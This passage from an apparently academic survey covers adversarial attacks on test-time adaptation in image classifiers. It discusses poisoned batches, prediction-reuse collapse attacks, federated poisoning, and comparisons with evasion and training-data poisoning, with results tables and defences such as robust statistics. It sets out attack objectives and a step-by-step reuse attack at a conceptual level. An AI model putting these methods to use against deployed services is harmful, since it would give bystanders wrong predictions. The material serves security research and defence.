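| TTT | Weights of the feature extractor | 100 images | CIFAR-10-C, glass blur | 36.90 points |
| DUA | Running normalisation statistics | 10 images | CIFAR-100, uncorrupted | 34.37 points |
| TENT | BN scales and shifts | 40 batches of 200 | CIFAR-10-C, low contrast | 15.20 points |
| RPL | BN scales and shifts | 40 batches of 200 | CIFAR-10-C, low contrast | 10.07 points |

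The best-known of these numbers is the drop from 76.20% to 41.83% after only ten images. The detailed results show that this drop belongs to DUA, although the paper's introduction attributes it to TTT. It is therefore evidence about the fragility of kept statistics, not about gradient steps. The test images were also uncorrupted, so adaptation had no distribution shift to correct.

The TTT result is the clearest evidence that poisoned inputs can reduce accuracy on other inputs through weight updates alone. The TTT models used group normalisation instead of BN and processed one image at a time, so poisoned and benign images shared neither a batch nor normalisation statistics. After 100 poisoned images, accuracy on glass-blurred images was 26.97%, compared with 61.90% for the same network with its weights frozen. TENT's drop in accuracy must also have come from the weight updates, because TENT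 recomputes its normalisation statistics from each batch and the test batches were benign.

TENT and RPL held up much better, considering that 40 batches contain 8,000 poisoned images. Cong and colleagues suggest that TTT is easier to attack because it changes the whole feature extractor, whereas the other methods change only the BN layers. The choice of poisoned images may matter too. If the target model gave every class equal probability for an image, that image would add nothing to TENT's weight update, because the entropy gradient is zero at that point. Maximum entropy is therefore an odd goal for an attacker who wants large gradients, although images optimised against a different model are unlikely to reach it exactly.

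Benign inputs can repair much of the damage from earlier poisoned ones. In one test on DUA, 500 benign images brought accuracy back to about 66%, whether they followed 50 or 500 poisoned images. Benign inputs seen before the attack offered little protection. DUA's accuracy ended at 44.43% when 500 poisoned images followed 500 benign ones, and a TTT model that had gained 8.5 points from 5,000 benign images lost 22.6 points to 100 poisoned ones.

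### Collapse, with and without an attacker

Recovery is not guaranteed. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) define a model as collapsed when its probability of predicting some class or set of classes has fallen to zero, even though those classes still occur in the inputs. They think further adaptation cannot repair a collapsed model, so the operator has to restore the source weights.

In the simple bias model, benign inputs that arrive after an attack can reduce the bias if the classes are well separated, or raise it further if the predictions are doubtful. Suppose an attack has raised the bias by 0.09 and stopped, and the next batch contains five benign trucks and five benign frogs. If their logits were +1 and −1 before the attack (73% confidence), they are now +1.09 and −0.91. The entropy push from the trucks is now stronger than the push from the frogs, so the next step raises the bias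 by another 0.02. If the logits were +3 and −3 before the attack (95% confidence), the push from the frogs is stronger and the bias falls by 0.014. The outcomes differ because the entropy push grows with confidence up to about 82% and shrinks after that.

The same arithmetic can make a model collapse without an attacker. A batch of ten truck images pushes the bias towards "truck" even if the senders are honest, and a camera beside a motorway may produce thousands of such batches in a row. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models collapsed over long periods of adaptation or on difficult streams of inputs. A user might also cause trouble by accident, by repeatedly resubmitting a photograph that the model gets wrong.

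RIP, short for "reusing of incorrect predictions", turns this last case into an attack. The attacker needs a set of labelled images and the labels that the target returns, and does not alter a single pixel:

1. Choose a victim class and submit images of it.
2. Keep the images that the model gets wrong.
3. Submit them again in later batches, adding any new mistakes.

Each round trains the model on its own mistakes. Many recent TTA methods make this worse by also training on augmented copies, which are randomly shifted, flipped or recoloured versions of each input. The copies of a misclassified image are scattered around it, some in regions that the model still assigns to the victim class, and all are given its wrong label. Training on them moves the decision boundary so that the wrong class includes them, which produces more mistakes for the attacker to reuse.

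Hoang and colleagues first simulated this over 120 updates, with two classes drawn from overlapping bell curves on a line. The model collapsed when the attacker reused inputs the model had misclassified and the model trained on augmented copies. It did not collapse when inputs were sampled at random instead. Without augmentation, the decision boundary moved, but the model still predicted both classes.

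They then attacked seven published methods for 500 rounds with batches of 64. The table gives the error rate averaged over classes for three of these methods and for the source model without adaptation.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: no attack | CIFAR-10-C: RIP | CIFAR-100-C: no attack | CIFAR-100-C: RIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9% | 72.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% | 46.2% |
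| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |

In these results the attack raised error, which is less severe than the collapse in the simulation. Under attack, all seven methods still did far better than the unadapted model on CIFAR-10-C, but all seven did worse than it on CIFAR-100-C, where an operator would have been better off without adaptation. PeTTA, an earlier method by the same three researchers, had the largest relative rise in error on CIFAR-10-C, at 39%. On ImageNet-C the rises were between 0% and 10%.

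Neither RIP nor the attack by Cong and colleagues requires seeing the target's weights, so Hoang and colleagues, who call RIP the first black-box attack on TTA, are too harsh in classing the other attack as white-box. Unlike that attack, RIP needs no substitute model or altered images, but it does need to see the target's predicted labels. It also has to occupy the input stream for a long time, because filling 500 batches of 64 takes 32,000 submissions, and on a busy service many benign inputs would arrive in between.

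### Updates shared between devices

Weight changes can also travel between machines. In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and, to keep that data private, sends only its weight changes to a server. The server averages the changes and sends the result back to every device. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the devices run TTA and some of them are malicious.

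The experiment had ten devices, five of them malicious, each of which poisoned half of every 100-image batch it processed. A quarter of all inputs were therefore poisoned, but none shared a batch with an honest device's images. The attacker sees only the averaged model that the server sends out. It uses past versions of this model to estimate how the other devices will change the next one, then crafts images that should do the most harm after averaging. It also keeps the internal features of these images close to those of benign ones, so that their effect carries over to devices with different data.

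The table shows the accuracy of the honest devices when they used TENT.

| Data set | Weight changes shared? | All devices honest | Five devices malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | No | 81.08% | 80.97% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Yes, by plain averaging | 81.19% | 77.95% |
| CIFAR-100-C | No | 68.59% | 67.18% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Yes, by plain averaging | 68.13% | 55.15% |

Sharing updates brought almost no benefit when all the devices were honest. When half were malicious, it lowered the honest devices' accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 13 points, leaving them barely above the frozen source model, which scored between 53% and 54%. Three more complex ways of combining the updates gave nearly the same results as plain averaging.

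The comparison is harder to interpret for CoTTA, which updates more of the model's weights. Honest devices using CoTTA lost more than 3 points on CIFAR-10-C even when devices did not share updates and the malicious ones could not affect them. Some of the loss in the shared setting must therefore come from something other than the malicious devices.

Iftee and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a single device, so controlling five out of ten devices is a much stronger attack than the one they describe. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C also fell as they reduced the batch size, from 63.47% with 200 images per batch to 47.01% with ten. They attribute this to each poisoned image having more weight in a small batch, but the poisoned share was the same at every size. Reducing the batch size also increased the rounds of sharing from 75 to 1,500, which gave the malicious devices twenty times as many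 chances to change the common model.

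## How the risk compares with evasion and data poisoning

Each of these attacks on TTA gives people wrong predictions for inputs that the attacker never touched. Attacks on fixed models have a longer history, and researchers usually divide them into evasion and data poisoning. Comparing the attacks on TTA with these two types shows how much of the risk is new and which existing defences might still work.

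### Evasion

In an evasion attack the model stays fixed, and the attacker changes the very input that the model is supposed to get wrong. A standard formulation comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013. Their classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰, such as a PDF file that carries malware, and looks for

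x* = argmin g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how far the attacker has moved from the original. The limit d_max stands for the cost of making changes and the need to keep the file working. Pushing the score just below zero would be enough to evade the filter, but its owner could then catch the file by adjusting the threshold slightly, so the attacker makes the score as low as the limit allows. An attacker who does not know g can train a substitute on similar data.

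Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how small the change can be. Their fast gradient sign method adds

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

to an image x with correct label y, where J is the training loss. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this shifts the score by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if the weights average 0.1, moving each value by 0.01 shifts the score by about 3. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits, with a more visible ε of 0.25, the method made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

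### Data poisoning

A poisoning attacker leaves the test inputs alone and tampers with the data from which the model learns. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, add a single point xₚ, with a label of the attacker's choosing, to the training set. If fₚ is the classifier that results and the labels yₖ are +1 or −1, the attacker solves

max over xₚ of Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ fₚ(xₖ))

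where the sum runs over a separate set of validation examples. Each term is zero when fₚ classifies an example correctly with some margin to spare, and grows as the mistake gets worse. The difficulty is that fₚ changes whenever xₚ does. The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem (where to put the point) around another (how the learner will respond), which makes the problem bilevel.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov illustrate experiments with a classifier trained on 100 images to tell two digits apart. A single poisoned image raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The image began as a copy of one digit, labeled as the other. Biggio and his coauthors call the need to control the label an important practical limitation. A spammer, for example, can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam.

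That attack is indiscriminate, since it aims to raise the error on all inputs. A targeted poisoning attack aims at one chosen test input. A backdoor attack makes the model mislabel any input that contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, without changing its other predictions.

### The batch attack beside them

Wu and colleagues write all three attacks as optimisation problems. Let xₜ be the target, y′ the wrong label that the attacker wants for it, and ℓ the loss between a prediction and a label. In simplified notation, the targeted versions are:

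- **Evasion:** choose δ to minimise ℓ(h(xₜ + δ; θ), y′), with δ no larger than ε.
- **Poisoning:** choose P to minimise ℓ(h(xₜ; θ(D ∪ P)), y′), where θ(D ∪ P) are the weights learned from clean training data D and poisoned data P.
- **Batch attack:** choose M to minimise ℓ(h(xₜ; θ(B ∪ M)), y′), where θ(B ∪ M) are the parameters after the model adapts to benign inputs B and malicious inputs M.

Evasion changes the input, while poisoning and the batch attack change θ instead. Training on D ∪ P takes many steps and usually needs labels, whereas adapting to B ∪ M needs no labels and takes one pass through the network, perhaps with one gradient step. The target xₜ also belongs to B, so the model adapts to the victim's input and the attacker's together.

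Because adaptation is so short, an attacker can use evasion methods to pursue the goal of data poisoning. Wu and colleagues craft their images by projected gradient descent, a common evasion method that takes repeated small gradient steps and moves any invalid pixel back into range after each one. Skipping the simulation of the weight update makes the attack about ten times faster to compute.

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) uses two risks to contrast batch attacks with evasion. Natural risk is the chance that a model gets an unaltered input wrong. Boundary risk is the chance that it gets the input right but would get a slightly altered version wrong. An evader exploits the boundary risk of a fixed model and cannot change its natural risk. A batch attack changes the model, so it can raise both risks for unaltered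 inputs.

| | Evasion | Training-data poisoning | Batch attack on TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must touch | The input to be misclassified | Part of the training data | Other inputs in the same batch or an earlier one |
| Change to the victim's input | Yes | None, except for a backdoor trigger | None, except in attacks that use a trigger |
| Labels or training access | Neither | A way into the training data; often control of labels too | Neither, though some attackers use the true labels of benign inputs to craft their own |
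| When the harm appears | As soon as the model classifies the altered input | After training | In the same batch through shared statistics; in the same or the next batch through weights |
| How long it lasts | One prediction | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | One batch, or longer if the system keeps its state |
| What would prevent it | Protecting the input from tampering | Securing the training data | Keeping untrusted inputs out of the batch, or making each prediction independent of other inputs |

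### Two precautions that stop working

Wu and colleagues base their argument on the last row of this comparison. A developer can prevent poisoning by getting the training data from a reliable source and keeping it secure, and a user can prevent evasion by protecting their input from tampering. With a fixed model, these two precautions together stop an attacker from changing a benign user's prediction. Under TTA, a stranger's input can still change the user's predicted label even when the developer and the user take both precautions.

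The argument holds for an honest user who wants a correct answer. It doesn't apply to a malware filter, where the attacker sends the input and doesn't want to protect it. The attacker can still evade the filter even if everyone else behaves well, and TTA adds a further risk.

Wu and colleagues also call their attack "an entirely new capability for adversaries", which goes too far. As they acknowledge in their appendix, poisoning can already make a model misclassify an input that nobody has altered. A user who receives a wrong label for an untouched photograph cannot tell which attack caused it, and could not have prevented either. The attacks do differ for the people who run the system, because checking the training data once, before release, no longer covers everything that determines the model's behaviour.

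A third precaution, keeping inputs secret, would hinder the attacker Wu and colleagues assume, who can read every benign input in the batch and knows the current weights. They suggest that this attacker could be a malicious insider. They also claim that the attack is easier to mount than poisoning because fewer people monitor test data. That claim fits poorly with the access the attack requires, since someone who can easily submit an image to a shared service can't easily read everyone else's.

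Later attacks don't need that access. Nguyen and Nguyen assume an attacker who knows only the source model, not other users' inputs or which TTA method is running. The attacker trains a set of malicious images to work in many simulated batches, then submits them, hoping they will be processed in the same batch as the victim's input.

Their attack also has features from more than one column. It works like a backdoor, forcing a chosen label on inputs that carry a trigger, but the attacker creates the backdoor in a clean model during deployment, without touching the training data. The victim's input must contain the trigger, which might be a sticker on a photographed object or a mark in content that the victim's application passes on. Protecting a digital file after capture would stop the mark but not the sticker.

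### Poisoning moved to deployment?

Rifat and colleagues describe the threat as fundamentally different from evasion and poisoning, because the attacker neither alters the inputs the model gets wrong nor has access to the training process. Others treat it as a form of poisoning. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it test-time data poisoning. Iftee and colleagues also place attacks on TTA in the poisoning literature, but add that adapting online and without labels changes where an attacker can interfere.

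The attack can be called poisoning because TTA is a kind of training. The model learns from data that outsiders supply, some of it malicious, and then makes mistakes on other inputs. An ordinary inductive model that its owner retrains on user data has the same problem. Six years before TENT, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) warned that attackers could poison online classifiers and classifiers retrained on data collected at test time, especially when the retraining is unsupervised or semi-supervised.

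Those who consider the threat new can point to three differences. The attacker needs no labels, nobody vets the data before the model learns from it, and the harm can appear in the same batch as the malicious data. Two older kinds of learner, which fall between a fixed model and TTA, help show how much each difference matters.

### Poisoning without labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and a great many unlabelled ones. Current methods have the model guess a label for each unlabelled example and then train on the guess, much as hard pseudo-labelling does at test time. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, shows how an attacker can control those guesses:

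1. Choose a target image, such as a frog, and the label it should receive, such as "truck".
2. Find a real truck among the labelled training images.
3. Create a series of blends that changes gradually from the truck to the frog, and add all of them, including the frog itself, to the unlabelled data.
4. Wait for training to spread the label. The model first learns the real truck, then guesses "truck" for the nearest blend, trains on that guess, and extends it to the next blend until it reaches the frog.

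Nobody attaches a wrong label. In one run that Carlini followed, the label took about 80 passes through the data to spread the whole way.

The attack succeeded in 67% of trials across three data sets and three leading methods when poisoned images made up only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. Each setting had only eight trials, because training one model could take days. A comparable attack on ordinary supervised learning that also used no wrong labels needed to poison 1% of the data. The poisoned models kept their normal accuracy on other images, so a routine accuracy test would not have exposed the attack.

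The absence of labels removes the obstacle that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov named, because no human decides which label the model learns for the attacker's input. This was already true in semi-supervised training, so it does not set TTA apart.

"No labels" can also mean that the attacker can craft malicious inputs without knowing the correct answers. The early work on TTA meets this condition only in part. Rifat and colleagues object that Wu and colleagues' attacker uses the true labels of benign inputs, which even an insider would not have. This objection applies to Wu and colleagues' indiscriminate attack, whose objective contains those labels, but not to their targeted attack, whose objective contains only the wrong label that the attacker wants. Rifat and colleagues designed an indiscriminate attack that uses the model's own features and predictions instead.

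Having people check every unlabelled image would defeat the point of using unlabelled data, which is to avoid paying for human attention. A quick check for obviously wrong images might be affordable, and would catch Carlini's crude blends, which look like double exposures. But when Carlini made smoother blends with an image generator and raised the poisoned share to 1%, the attack still succeeded in nine of ten trials. TTA operators have the same reason not to check inputs by hand, and usually less time to do it.

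More accurate semi-supervised methods were also easier to poison. Carlini attributes this to their learning more from the unlabelled data, which gives an attacker who controls some of that data more influence. He therefore expects better training methods to make the problem worse. TeBN has a similar weakness, because the attacker exploits the same shared statistics that supply most of the accuracy gain. More labelled examples often made models harder to poison in Carlini's experiments, but TTA has no labelled examples from the new conditions.

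### Learners that never stop training

An online learner updates its weights after every example, so it has no finished training set to inspect. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies linear classifiers that learn this way from a labelled stream. Some of the attackers it considers target only the final model, while others try to cause errors throughout the stream, for example to mislead a tool that predicts share prices.

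The order of examples now matters, because each one changes the starting point for all later updates. Let wₜ be the weights in use at time t, F the attacker's objective, and xᵢ the example that arrives at time i. Wang and Chaudhuri calculate the effect of changing xᵢ:

- If i ≥ t, ∂F(wₜ)/∂xᵢ = 0.
- If i < t, the chain rule multiplies together the effects of every update from wᵢ₊₁ to wₜ.

The zero in the first case means that a malicious example cannot affect predictions made before or when it arrives. In the second case, its effect can fade or persist. Online learners whose learning rate fell quickly were more vulnerable, probably because later clean examples did little to correct the early damage.

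These attackers know the entire stream, including its future, which is unrealistic. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers a weaker attacker, who sees the stream only up to the present and can insert examples only at fixed positions. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) also assumes the attacker can't see the future. It treats each perturbation as an action in a control problem, and shows attacks on both supervised and unsupervised learners. Poisoning a model that learns continuously and without labels was therefore an established idea before TENT.

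*Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) observes that most work on poisoning has assumed a fixed training set, while more and more applications update their models from a stream of data. It adds that a stream is harder to attack because the attacker has to predict both the incoming data and the state of the model, including the effects of earlier poisoning, before deciding what to submit next.

An attacker who exploits TeBN can skip most of this forecasting, because the attack only has to work on the current batch. The remaining uncertainty is which other inputs will be in that batch.

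### Where the boundary lies

The same-batch effect is the strongest argument for calling the risk new, but it does not apply to every TTA method. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) updates the weights after the prediction by default, so, as in online learning, each update affects only later predictions. An operator can change this by running the batch through the model a second time. The normalisation statistics, however, do affect predictions for the same batch.

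| Learner | Where the label for the attacker's input comes from | Earliest prediction that the input can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, trained once | The attacker or a human labeller | The first after release |
| Semi-supervised model, trained once | The model's own guess | The first after release |
| Online learner in Wang and Chaudhuri's setting | It arrives with the input | The next one |
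| TENT's weights, in the default order | No label; the model's own confidence drives the update | The next batch |
| TeBN's statistics | No label | The same batch |

Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Harm caused by changes to the model's weights is a form of online poisoning, and calling it that connects it to existing work. Harm caused by shared statistics differs in that it needs no learning in the usual sense, can affect inputs that arrived at the same moment, and under TeBN lasts only for that batch.

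Su and colleagues make a similar distinction for a different purpose. They suspect that Wu and colleagues' images are tailored to the statistics of the current batch, and that the results therefore overstate how badly an attacker can corrupt the adaptation process itself. This criticism is fair if the concern is lasting damage to the model, but the user still gets a wrong label whether or not the attack also corrupts the weights.

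A benign user is safe from other people's inputs if everything that determines the prediction apart from the user's own input, including weights, normalisation statistics and stored examples, was fixed before the attacker's input arrived. A frozen model meets this condition for every input submitted after its release, and so does MEMO, even though it adapts. An inductive model that has learned from an attacker's data does not, so the terms "inductive" and "transductive" do not exactly separate the models that meet the condition from those that don't.

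Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every Sunday on the week's messages. A hostile message that arrives on Monday cannot affect how the filter sorts Monday's mail. It can affect how the filter sorts the next week's mail, but the provider has six days to discard suspicious messages before retraining, and can then test the new filter on correctly labelled mail and keep the old one if the results look wrong. If the filter used TeBN, the hostile message could change how the filter classifies every message in its own batch, before anyone could compare the adapted filter with the old one.

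The lack of vetting is therefore partly a choice. A photo-sharing site that labels uploads overnight could hold back a batch and examine it, but a service that has to answer within a second could run only automatic checks. Testing the adapted model is harder in either case, because it requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and an operator with plenty of those would have less need to adapt without labels.

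Constant updates also make a model harder to attack. Su and colleagues point out that many attacks on fixed models query the same model repeatedly with slightly different inputs. An attacker can't do this to a model that updates after each query, and sending many queries from one account may raise an alarm.

### Which defences carry over

A defence against evasion or poisoning can help under TTA if it limits how much some inputs can change an estimate, or how much the prediction changes when the estimate does. It fails if it relies on the model staying unchanged after release.

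Robust statistics have the most direct use. Estimating a mean from data that are partly malicious is the same problem whether the data come from a training set or a test batch, so an operator can replace the mean with the median, as Park and colleagues do. Another option, which Wu and colleagues test, is to blend the batch's statistics with those from training:

μ = τ μ_train + (1 − τ) μ_batch

An attacker cannot change μ_train, so the attacker's influence on the mean is multiplied by 1 − τ. In the earlier example, the malicious values raised the batch mean to 0.55, just above the target's 0.5. If the training mean is 0 and τ is 0.6, the blended mean is only 0.22 and the label stays the same. To flip it, the malicious values would have to add up to more than 250 instead of 100. But the blend also weakens the correction for real shifts. If fog moves the true mean from 0 to 2, the blended mean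 is 0.8, so more than half of the shift remains uncorrected.

Wang and Chaudhuri's online learner has a feasible-set defence, which moves any example outside a permitted range back inside it. Applying this defence to pixels would not stop Wu and colleagues' attack, because every malicious image is already valid. Applying it to features might be more effective. In the same example, clipping features at 3 would limit the ten malicious values to a total of 30, far below the 100 the attack needs. However, the range is hard to choose. A developer can set it using training data, but a real distribution shift may move benign inputs outside it, and the operator turned on adaptation to handle those inputs.

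Adversarial training carries over less directly. Goodfellow and colleagues add altered images to the training loss:

J̃ = α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + η, y)

with α = 0.5 and η from the fast gradient sign method, recalculated as the model changes. This lowered the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise left it at 86% or more, so the model has to practise on the worst cases.

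The target of a batch attack has no η, so it is not obvious that this training should help. Wu and colleagues' reasoning is that altered images also disturb the BN statistics during training, so the network learns to cope with disturbed statistics. They also cite work in which adversarial training reduced the effect of data poisoning. The protection has a gap, however. The training covers changes up to a fixed size in one image, while a group of malicious images can shift the shared statistics by more than any such change would. (In practice, Rifat and colleagues found the defences available by 2025 almost ineffective against their own attack.)

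Cleaning the training set does not protect a TTA system from malicious test inputs, because those inputs were never in the training set. It still protects the source model, which an attacker could poison before adaptation. One of Carlini's defences identifies poisoned examples by how the model's predictions for them change over the course of training. This does not work for a TTA system that sees each batch once and takes a single step, because there is no series of predictions to examine.

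Certificates for fixed models fail for a more basic reason, which is that they assume the parameters don't change. A certificate against evasion proves that, for a given set of parameters, no change smaller than a certain size can alter an input's label. A batch attack leaves the victim's input unchanged and alters its label by changing the parameters. A valid certificate would have to cover every set of parameters that an attacker could induce through the rest of the batch. Certificates against poisoning do allow for malicious data, but the one that Wang and Chaudhuri discuss applies to offline learning, where the developer trains on a complete data set before using the model.

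## What attackers have achieved with full and with limited knowledge

Researchers have no certificate that covers every state an attacker could induce, so they estimate the danger of TTA by attacking it themselves. Their results range from almost complete control over a chosen prediction to almost no effect. Much of this variation comes from what each team assumes the attacker knows and what share of the inputs the attacker can supply.

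A white-box attacker knows the current model in full, including any weights changed during adaptation. A grey-box attacker knows only part of it, usually the source model's weights, which anyone can download if the operator started from a public model.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues call their white-box attack the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). The attacker is the insider described earlier, who knows the current weights and can read every benign image in the batch. The attack can be targeted, indiscriminate, or stealthy targeted. The stealthy targeted version makes the model mislabel the chosen image while keeping its predictions for the other benign images correct.

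The optimisation has two levels. The inner level is the system's own adaptation to the batch, which changes its parameters from θ to θ′. The outer level is the attacker's choice of the malicious images M. In the stealthy attack, the attacker chooses M to minimise

ℓ(h(xₜ; θ′), y′) + ω · ℓ(other benign images, their true labels)

where xₜ is the target, y′ is the wrong label and ω sets how much the attacker cares about the bystanders. With ω = 0, this is the plain targeted attack. The indiscriminate attack instead maximises the loss on all the benign images. The stealthy attack therefore needs true labels, as the indiscriminate one does.

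In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues save time by having the attacker treat the weights as fixed, although the system under attack still updates them. The attacker does recompute the statistics after every change to the images.

They tested the shortcut in 45 settings, covering every combination of five TTA methods, three benchmarks and three numbers of malicious images. In 34 of these, the success rates with and without the shortcut differed by less than one percentage point, and the largest gap was 2.5 points. With the shortcut, the attacker also does not need to know which TTA method the system runs.

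### Results with full knowledge

The experiments used 750 batches for each CIFAR benchmark and 375 for ImageNet-C. In each batch, Wu and colleagues picked a target image and a wrong label at random. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of batches in which the model assigned that label to the target.

| Benchmark | Malicious images out of 200 | TeBN | The other five methods |
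|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% to 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% to 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 82.9% to 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.1% to 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 71.6% to 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 99.9% to 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 57.9% to 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 92.8% to 98.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% |

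Even the lowest of these rates is far above chance. Without an attack, TeBN mislabels about 11% of CIFAR-10-C images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would come up about 1% of the time.

ImageNet-C was the easiest benchmark to attack, although it has 1,000 classes. One likely reason is that an attacker can set about 150,000 pixel values in an ImageNet-C image, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR image. The ImageNet-C model also has more BN layers and makes more mistakes even without an attack, and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

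The methods that update weights were harder to attack than TeBN, especially with few malicious images. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their attack exploiting only the shared statistics, but their own test is evidence against that explanation. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in 57.9% of batches against conjugate pseudo-labelling, a variant of the pseudo-label method, and simulating the weight update raised this only to 59.4%. The updates may instead make benign predictions more confident and so harder to flip.

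The indiscriminate attack also did the most damage on ImageNet-C. Twenty malicious images raised TeBN's error rate on the benign images from 47.79% to 79.03%, and TENT's from 45.45% to 75.01%. For TeBN, that is about 56 extra mistakes among the 180 benign images, or nearly three per malicious image. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images raised TeBN's error rate from 10.73% to 28.02%, or about 28 extra mistakes among 160 benign images.

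An attacker who wants to avoid notice can accept a lower success rate to limit the loss of accuracy on other benign images. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C and ω = 0.1, that accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the targeted attack still succeeded in more than 75% of batches.

### Malicious images that look ordinary

In these experiments the attacker could set pixels to any valid value, so a person checking the batch might notice the malicious images. Wu and colleagues also tested two kinds of disguise on ImageNet-C. The first limited the change in each pixel value to 8/255 of its range, about 3%, which is almost invisible. With this limit, the attacker needed 32 malicious images per batch for nearly certain success, compared with 16 without it.

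The other disguise is for batches that already contain images of bad weather. The attacker adds artificial snow to clean images, optimises its pattern, and submits the images among photographs with ordinary artificial snow. With twenty such images, the attack succeeded against TeBN in 64% of snow batches, and the equivalent attack with fog succeeded in 84% of fog batches. There were only 25 batches for each kind of weather, so the difference is five batches.

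Disguising the malicious images seems to weaken the attack much more when the goal is to harm the whole batch. Rifat and colleagues ran the indiscriminate version of DIA on ImageNet-C with 40 malicious images and the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. TeBN's error rose by less than 8 points, from 43.78% to 51.54%. Wu and colleagues had raised it by 31 points with 20 unrestricted images. The limit may not explain the entire gap, because the two studies used differently trained versions of ResNet-50, and Rifat and colleagues optimised the images for 100 steps instead of 500.

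### Taking away the inside view

Su and colleagues object that DIA depends on knowledge a real attacker would rarely have, so results obtained with it may overstate the risk. Customers do not see the weights, which the provider's servers update, and they do not normally see each other's inputs. Su and colleagues add that experiments should make the attacker submit images while the system is serving other people, and should count every one of those images towards a budget. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, all the poisoned images arrived first.

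In the Realistic Test-Time Data Poisoning protocol, the attacker knows the source model but sees only their own images and the system's responses to them. To keep up with the system's changing weights, the attacker trains a local copy of the source model to match the live system's class probabilities on the images already submitted. This still assumes that the service returns probabilities, since labels alone would give the attacker less to imitate.

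The attacker also has to cause errors on images they cannot see. Su and colleagues make the poisoned images produce internal features similar to those of ordinary images, hoping that what the model learns from the poisoned images will carry over. They argue that if the feature distributions match, the attacker's loss should be about the same on both sets of images. This argument is not convincing on its own, because the source model misclassifies the poisoned images but gets most of the ordinary ones right, so the two sets must differ in some feature that it uses. A better explanation, which they also offer, is that the model reinforces its mistakes on the poisoned images as it adapts, and the changed weights then affect its predictions on other images with similar features.

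They designed two attack objectives to go with this constraint. The high-entropy attack removes probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the others. The low-entropy attack, meant for systems that ignore uncertain inputs, makes the model confidently wrong. It pairs each class with a different wrong class so that no single label becomes suspiciously common.

### What the stricter protocol changed

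Su and colleagues tested seven TTA methods on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with the systems adapting continuously as one corruption followed another. The table shows the error rate on benign images. They call this the "attack success rate", a term that elsewhere means the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended wrong prediction. Their "success rate" therefore averages 18.28% even when there is no attack.

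| Method | No attack | DIA, adapted to the protocol | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 26.04% | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| RPL | 21.00% | 21.87% | 51.99% | 72.40% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 18.94% | 45.20% | 29.73% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 18.56% | 34.00% | 18.67% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 19.46% | 26.80% | 24.56% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.72% | 18.12% | 17.54% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 17.77% | 19.06% | 17.00% |
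| Average | 18.28% | 20.05% | 35.61% | 36.25% |

The adapted version of DIA raised the average error by less than 2 points, which supports the claim that DIA depends heavily on its original assumptions. The two new attacks roughly doubled the average error under the same rules, but the effect varied widely between methods. Under both new attacks, TENT and RPL had error rates well above the unadapted model's 43.81%, so an operator would have done better to leave adaptation off. The error rates of CoTTA and ROID hardly changed. Both methods mix newly adapted weights with older or original ones, which limits how far a run of bad inputs can move the model.

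On CIFAR-100-C, TENT had an error rate of 60.25% with no attacker, compared with 46.23% for the unadapted model. The high-entropy attack raised TENT's error rate to 92.08%. Two weaker attacks lowered it from 60.25%, one of them to 33.87%, perhaps because their images counteracted the damage TENT was doing to the model. On ImageNet-C, the high-entropy attack raised the average error of four methods from 60.30% to 68.04%, still well below the unadapted model's 82.08%.

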